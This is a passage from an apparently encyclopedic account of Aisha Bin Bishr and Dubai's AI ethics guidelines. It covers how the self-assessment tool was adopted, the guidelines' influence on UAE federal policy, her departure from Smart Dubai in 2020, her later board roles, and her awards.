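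The other weak point is innovation. The launch announcement warned that companies might hold back research because they were unsure what the government would do later. Voluntary guidelines only partly solve that problem, because they give companies an idea of what the government wants but not of which parts will become law.

Al Nasser was more explicit about what the guidelines should lead to. At the launch, he hoped for common policies on ethical AI "not just in Dubai but around the world". A year later, he said he wanted the guidelines to become a blueprint for governments drafting "pragmatic AI laws and regulations". His view is compatible with Bin Bishr's, but in these two statements she explained why laws should wait, while he described the guidelines as preparation for them.

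### The first year of use

By February 2020, developers had used the self-assessment tool on 18 AI projects, 15 of them from the Roads and Transport Authority. The authority was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and made it mandatory for all its AI systems. According to Smart Dubai, the tool helped the authority find ethical gaps that had gone unnoticed, and staff said they had learned more about transparency and accountability. Smart Dubai's announcement does not describe the gaps or explain how the authority fixed them, details that would have been the best evidence that the tool worked.

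The AI Lab had developed the other three projects with government partners. They were the school finder, a system for the Dubai Health Authority that detected when emergency room patients were getting worse, and a system that assessed the risk of customs declarations. The Lab used the tool on everything it was developing.

All 18 projects came from organisations that had made the tool part of their own procedures. Smart Dubai reported no private companies using it, although companies were one of the three intended groups of users. Some may have tried it without reporting it. Based on these figures, the tool seems to have spread almost only where managers required it.

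Smart Dubai also counted 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages since the launch, or about 44 a day. That is a fair amount of interest in a technical policy document, though a visit may last only a few seconds and one person can make many.

### Were the principles too broad?

The obvious criticism of the toolkit is that its principles were too general to settle hard cases and that nobody enforced them. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, discussed the first point in an early 2019 article for the government network Apolitical. He wrote that some people thought governments should drop such principles as too broad to mean much and instead teach public servants to use good judgement alongside AI.

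"We do not necessarily disagree with this point of view," he replied. He wondered whether Smart Dubai would still be focusing on the toolkit in three years, and expected that other policies might work better. Bin Bishr made no similar concession in either of her two statements.

Collinge argued in defence that cities learn by doing. National and international bodies are far from the places where people use AI, he said, while a city can build a system, test it, see what goes wrong and improve its guidance. In his account, the AI Lab would supply the projects, the self-assessment tool would supply evidence about them, and the Advisory Board would give direction. Cities Today's unsigned article *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes much the same case, in wording closer to Collinge's than to Bin Bishr's. Like Collinge, it compares the Lab to a production line and stresses that no single profession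 has all the answers.

Learning by doing is a good reason to publish imperfect guidelines early, but a weaker reason to keep them voluntary, because a city learns faster when more organisations take part and someone checks their reports. The transport authority is the best example of both points. Its experience shows that practical use can reveal problems a developer has missed, and it produced most of the evidence because it had stopped treating the toolkit as optional.

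To learn from the first year, Smart Dubai watched people use the tool in several study sessions and consulted on how to improve the guidelines. The Advisory Board also discussed new tools to help developers make systems fairer, more private and easier to explain.

### What became of the guidelines

Digital Dubai, which took over Smart Dubai's work in 2021, soon acknowledged that principles were not enough. Its paper *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI* says that companies often do not know how to apply them. The Advisory Board had proposed a training course for officials and executives, similar to what the critics in Collinge's article had wanted. Digital Dubai also planned three trials of AI assurance, in which outsiders check whether a system is as safe and fair as its developer claims. The trials would have addressed the toolkit's main weakness, its reliance on self-assessment.

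The guidelines most clearly influenced the federal government. Its *AI Ethics* document of December 2022 has eight principles, and the first four repeat Dubai's commitments to make AI systems fair, accountable, transparent and "as explainable as technically possible". According to Song, the federal AI office worked with Dubai's AI Lab and drew on the Dubai guidelines. The federal document's introduction also repeats whole phrases from the toolkit's web page, and the instructions in UAE Government's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* are nearly identical to Dubai's. Smart Dubai had made this easy by publishing the tool under a licence that let other governments copy and adapt it.

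The federal version is more complete, with detailed guidelines for all eight principles, including safety, privacy, human values and the environment. For example, designated people should be able to override a system that significantly affects people's lives, and AI should not make decisions about lethal force. It also recommends outside audits of systems used for critical decisions. The federal government copied both the text and the voluntary approach, so this version is also non-binding.

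Song's case study later presented Dubai's principles as a model for other cities. U4SSC, the UN-backed smart city initiative, gave it some authority by publishing it, but Song worked for Digital Dubai and the reviewer, Okan Geray, was a member of the original Advisory Board. The study is good evidence of what the principles were, but poor evidence of how many organisations followed them. It claims "widespread adoption", yet its figures on use are the same 18 projects and 17,178 visits that Smart Dubai had announced in 2020. It also describes the self-assessment tool as a test of whether an organisation's data and technology are ready for AI, not as a test of ethics.

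At an AI retreat in Dubai in 2024, a participant named Al Falasi said that nobody would abide by a framework unless it became law, according to Zawya's *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance*. He was talking about data governance, but the same objection applies to the voluntary toolkit. The federal government nevertheless issued another non-binding text that June, a charter with 12 principles, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Six years after Bin Bishr called the field too immature for fixed rules, Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) still found no specific UAE law on AI, only a "patchwork of policies, initiatives and guidelines".

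In April 2025 Dubai tightened its approach to its own departments when Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation launched an AI Policy for Government Entities, a single framework for all departments. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) lists the policy's principles as explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Explainability was already in the 2019 guidelines, while interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, is more of an engineering goal than an ethical one. The announcement does not mention the toolkit or any penalties for departments that ignore the policy.

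Digital Dubai's next framework, released in April 2026, deals mainly with AI adoption. It sorts AI projects by whether they serve staff or the public and whether they carry out tasks or supply information. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* refers to ethics only in general terms. Training for departments' chief AI officers also focuses on the newer policy and framework, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce*.

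The 2019 toolkit seems to have fallen out of use without being formally withdrawn. Its self-assessment page now lists Digital Dubai as the owner, but still describes the guidelines as recommended and the results as unaudited. Dubai Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024) commits the culture authority to "the AI Ethics Guidelines" without specifying whether these are the Dubai or the federal version. The 2025 policy has probably replaced the toolkit in practice for government departments.

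The need for such checks has grown. By November 2026, 20 Dubai government bodies were running more than 90 AI applications, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) and TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* (2026). That is five times the number of projects that went through the self-assessment tool in its first year.

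## Departure in 2020, the creation of Digital Dubai, and later work

Bin Bishr began her last year at Smart Dubai with wider powers. In January 2020 the Ruler issued Law No. 1 of 2020, which renamed the Smart Dubai Office the Smart Dubai Department and repealed the founding law of 2015. According to Emirates 24/7, the Department still oversaw the government's information technology, shared systems and common portal. It had to submit its plans and policies to the Executive Council for approval and draft performance indicators with the Council's General Secretariat. Under the law, the Ruler would appoint the Department's Director General by decree.

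Law No. 2 of 2020 did more to expand the Director General's own powers, because it put the Dubai Data Establishment under her supervision. She could now approve its general policy, strategic and operational plans, internal structure and projects, according to Dubai Media's *Mohammed bin Rashid amends Law on the Establishment of Dubai Data Establishment*. Its chief executive, Younus Al Nasser, now reported to her, although the chairman of the Executive Council filled that post. In 2017 the chairman of Smart Dubai's board, not Bin Bishr, had issued the emirate's detailed data policies. She held the new powers for less than a year.

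### Government work during the pandemic

Early in the pandemic, the Executive Council's General Secretariat told departments to switch off their fingerprint attendance machines and steer customers to online services. It also allowed pregnant, elderly and disabled employees, and those with weak immune systems, to work from home.

Smart Dubai already had most of the systems this required. Over 58,000 government employees could record their attendance on a mobile app, and suppliers could send invoices and follow tenders without visiting an office. In Dubai Media's *Smart Dubai's robust infrastructure and smart solutions support Dubai Govt's efforts*, Bin Bishr said these systems would keep departments running "in any environment".

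The government's internal network needed more capacity. Al Bawaba's press release *Smart Dubai's Digital Services and Programs Facilitate Government Operations During COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a 300% expansion. The network carried 322,000 online meetings between March and October 2020, or about 1,300 a day. These numbers suggest that the systems coped with the load, but they don't measure how well people worked from home.

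### When she left

Bin Bishr left Smart Dubai in the second half of 2020, probably before late November. No decree ending her term and no farewell statement from her seem to be publicly available, so the date is inferred from indirect evidence, none of which explains why she left.

She was still Director General on 30 June 2020, when Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai wins Best Smart City Innovation Impact* included her comments on an award from a finance magazine. Her membership of the Dubai Council, where she worked on government development, ended in July. She may have left Smart Dubai at about the same time, but the end of her council membership doesn't establish that.

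From then on, Al Nasser usually spoke for Smart Dubai. He did so on 29 August, in Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai launches new professional diploma*, and on 7 November, in a Dubai Media Office statement about the GITEX technology fair. He had often spoken for it while Bin Bishr was in charge, so these statements are weak evidence that she had left. The fifth-anniversary review that Dubai Media Office published on 25 November is better evidence because it leaves her out, and an organisation would normally quote its founding head on such an occasion if she were still there.

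One report that Bin Bishr was still Director General in December 2020 was probably based on an old biography. When Emaar Development, a Dubai property company, made her its vice-chairman that month, Gulf News wrote that she "is Director General of the Smart Dubai Office", but the Office had changed its name eleven months earlier. Emirates Woman later made the same mistake, calling her Director General in its introduction to an interview in which she described Smart Dubai as "now known as Digital Dubai".

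The company's stock exchange announcement, Emaar Development (2020), doesn't settle the question. It mentions no government post for her, but it also omits the new chairman's job at the airline Emirates.

The strongest evidence that she left in 2020 is Emaar Development's *Corporate Governance Report for 2020* (2021), which calls her the "former founding Director General" and dates her term from 2015 to 2020. A separate table of the directors' other positions lists her at two public bodies, neither of them Smart Dubai. Directors had to tell the company when such information changed, so a mistake is less likely there than in a newspaper's summary of her career. Siim Sikkut's book *Digital Government Excellence* (2022) gives the same years, but its chapter on her shares whole phrases with the company's biography of her, so it adds little independent support.

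### The Dubai Digital Authority

Bin Bishr had been gone for at least five months when Sheikh Mohammed created the Dubai Digital Authority, known as Digital Dubai, in June 2021. The law brought five bodies under the new Authority, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office:

- the Smart Dubai Department
- the Smart Dubai Government Establishment, which ran the shared systems
- the Dubai Data Establishment
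- the Dubai Electronic Security Center
- the Dubai Statistics Center

The Ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, made the Authority responsible for information technology, data, digital transformation and information security. Information security and official statistics were the main additions to Smart Dubai's work. The Authority could also approve policies and strategies, whereas the Department had needed the Executive Council's approval for its plans. Sheikh Mohammed valued Dubai's digital economy at AED 100 billion and wanted to double the digital sector's contribution within two years.

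The Supreme Legislation Committee's *Law No. (9) of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (2022) appears to cite the founding law as Law No. 1 of 2021.

Sheikh Mohammed appointed Hamad Obaid Al Mansouri, who had sat with Bin Bishr on the Smart Dubai Office's first board, as the Authority's Director General. He succeeded her only loosely, taking charge of a larger body some months after she had left. It is unclear who headed Smart Dubai in between. Al Nasser was still an Assistant Director General on 10 December 2020, when Smart Dubai (2020) quoted him at the end of GITEX.

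Her former colleagues provided much of the continuity. Zawya's *Dubai Digital Authority lays foundations for the emirate's future*, a 2021 press release, quotes Al Mansouri alongside the heads of the bodies under him. Al Nasser still ran the Data Establishment and Lootah the shared systems. The release lists only four bodies and leaves out the Smart Dubai Department, perhaps because the Authority had replaced it.

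### Emaar Development

Bin Bishr took up her main company post, a seat on the board of Emaar Development, on 20 November 2017, two years into her term at Smart Dubai. Emaar Development builds homes and commercial property for sale in the UAE. It classed her as an independent, non-executive director, so she helped oversee the business without managing it.

She became vice-chairman on 17 December 2020 because of a new governance code for listed companies, which barred anyone from being both chairman and an executive. Mohamed Alabbar, the founder, gave up the chair and stayed on as an executive director, and the board elected Adnan Kazim of Emirates as chairman and Bin Bishr as vice-chairman. She had already served on the board for three years, so the appointment was a promotion rather than a move from government into business.

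Emaar Development's *Integrated Annual Report 2022* still lists her as vice-chairman. She was the only woman among the seven directors. The company reported that women chaired half of its committees, so she probably chaired at least one.

She had left the post by 2024. Emaar Development's *Corporate Governance Report for 2024* (2025) lists a different woman, Ayesha Binlootah, as vice-chairman and does not include Bin Bishr among the directors. Binlootah and two other new directors joined on 18 April 2023, which is probably when Bin Bishr's term ended.

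Several biographies are out of date on this point. Forbes Middle East still called her vice-chairwoman in a biography that was online in May 2024, and the business forum ABLF does the same in an undated one.

### Universities, the Sharjah research park and Shaffra

Bin Bishr's university roles also overlapped with her government career. By the end of 2020 she was a trustee of the Higher Colleges of Technology, where she had taken her first degree, and an adviser to the University of Sharjah's computing college and to the University of Wollongong. The Dubai International Project Management Forum's speaker biography from about 2024 calls her a board member of the University of Wollongong in Dubai. It does not specify whether the board is advisory or governing, so this may be the same advisory role.

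The same biography lists her as a board member of the Sharjah Research, Technology and Innovation Park, a centre for start-ups and applied research in the neighbouring emirate. The park's own profile, *H.E. Dr. Aisha Bint Butti Bin Bishr*, confirms a connection but gives neither her position nor a starting date. It is mostly about her time at Smart Dubai and presents the forecast of a billion sheets of paper as something she achieved.

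Her work with Shaffra, a UAE technology company, was a bigger change of direction. Alharith Alatawi and Alfred Manasseh founded it in 2023, and Bin Bishr was its non-executive chairwoman, according to the biography from about 2024. At first Shaffra sold "metaverse" services, three-dimensional virtual spaces where organisations could meet their customers. Forbes Middle East predicted that her leadership would make it a "trailblazer" in that market.

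The company then moved into AI. In 2025 it offered software for building "AI employees", according to Zawya's *Shaffra unveils new full-stack AI employee platform at GITEX Global 2025*, a press release. Clients design these digital workers and choose the documents used to answer questions. In August 2026 Shaffra opened an office in Azerbaijan to sell AI for call centres, sales and project management, according to Wamda's *UAE's Shaffra expands beyond the GCC with Azerbaijan launch* (2026). Bin Bishr had already said in 2017, at the launch of Smart Dubai's AI Lab, that she wanted AI to replace call centres.

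Shaffra claims to have saved its clients more than two million working hours a month in 2025. That would equal the full-time work of roughly 12,500 people, a very large figure for a company that had raised a little over $10 million. The figure is the company's own calculation, and "saved" hours can mean anything from eliminated jobs to estimates of how long tasks used to take.

The evidence for her three most recent roles dates mainly from about 2024, so it is uncertain whether she still held them in 2026, but Emaar Development's own reports show that she had left.

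### Her views on AI since 2020

Bin Bishr has stayed positive about AI in city government. In her undated interview with Emirates Woman, she said that Dubai was using AI "extensively to improve public services and enhance city management". She said that connected devices and blockchain were also changing the city, and that together these technologies were setting a new standard for smart cities worldwide.

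She also returned to the argument she had made at Smart Dubai, that technology should serve people's well-being. She had usually spoken of making people happier, but now she also said that technology should create "more equitable living conditions for all citizens". That goal is more demanding than raising an average happiness score, because the average can rise while some residents gain nothing.

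In the interview, she gave no example of an AI system that had made Dubai fairer, and didn't discuss privacy, mistaken decisions or jobs. She also didn't say whether governments should now regulate AI by law. In 2019 and 2020 she had argued that the field was too immature for fixed rules. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and she has chaired a company that sells it, but her position on regulation in 2025 and 2026 is difficult to establish.

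### Awards and rankings

Emaar Development's report for 2020 and the speaker biography from about 2024 together list most of her awards. The table groups them by who gave them.

| Kind | Year | Award | Giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government honour | 2013 | Community Service Medal | Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, interior minister |
| Government honour | 2024 | Award of Excellent Government Service | Sheikh Mohammed, Ruler of Dubai |
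| University award | 2017 | Outstanding Alumni Award | University of Manchester's Middle East centre |
| Media ranking | 2020 | Top 10 most powerful businesswomen in the Middle East | Forbes Middle East |
| Media prize | 2017 | Excellence in Strategic Leadership | Entrepreneur Middle East |
| Event prize | 2012 | Corporate Management Excellence | Middle East Women Leaders Excellence Awards |
| Event prize | 2015 | Woman in Public Sector | Global Women in Leadership Economic Forum |
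| Event prize | 2016 | Woman in Government | Arab Women Awards |
| Event prize | 2019 | Digital Transformation Award | Achieving Women Awards |
| Event prize | About 2024 | Innovation Leadership Award | Smart City Expo World Congress, Hangzhou |

The 2024 honour is the most significant because it came from the Ruler who had appointed her, several years after she left. It suggests that she remained in good standing with him, though the source for the honour is a speaker biography, not an official announcement. The same biography lists a Lifetime Achievement Award without a year or a clear indication of who gave it.

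The Forbes ranking dates from February 2020, when she still ran a government department, and it reflected her influence in public office more than success in business. Most of the event prizes were for women. They show that conference organisers and business groups knew her work, but they are weaker evidence of results, because organisers rarely check a winner's programmes in depth.

### The "first woman" claim

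Emaar Development, Sikkut's book and ABLF all describe Bin Bishr as the first woman in the world to lead a smart city's transformation. They use nearly identical words, and ABLF's biography matches Emaar Development's for several sentences, so the claim was probably copied from a single text. None of the three names the other cities considered or explains how anyone checked the claim.

The claim would be true only if no woman, including any mayor or city technology chief, had led another city's digital programme before Bin Bishr took over the Smart Dubai task force in 2014. A narrower claim, limited to heads of government bodies created solely to make a whole city "smart", is more likely to be true, but mainly because few cities had such a body. The biographies do not distinguish between the two claims.

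They are also imprecise about her part in the smart city indicators that Dubai tested for ITU. Emaar Development's report for 2020 says in one paragraph that she "led the creation" of the first global benchmark for smart cities, and in another that she "co-led" it. The second version is more believable because she developed the indicators with UN agencies.
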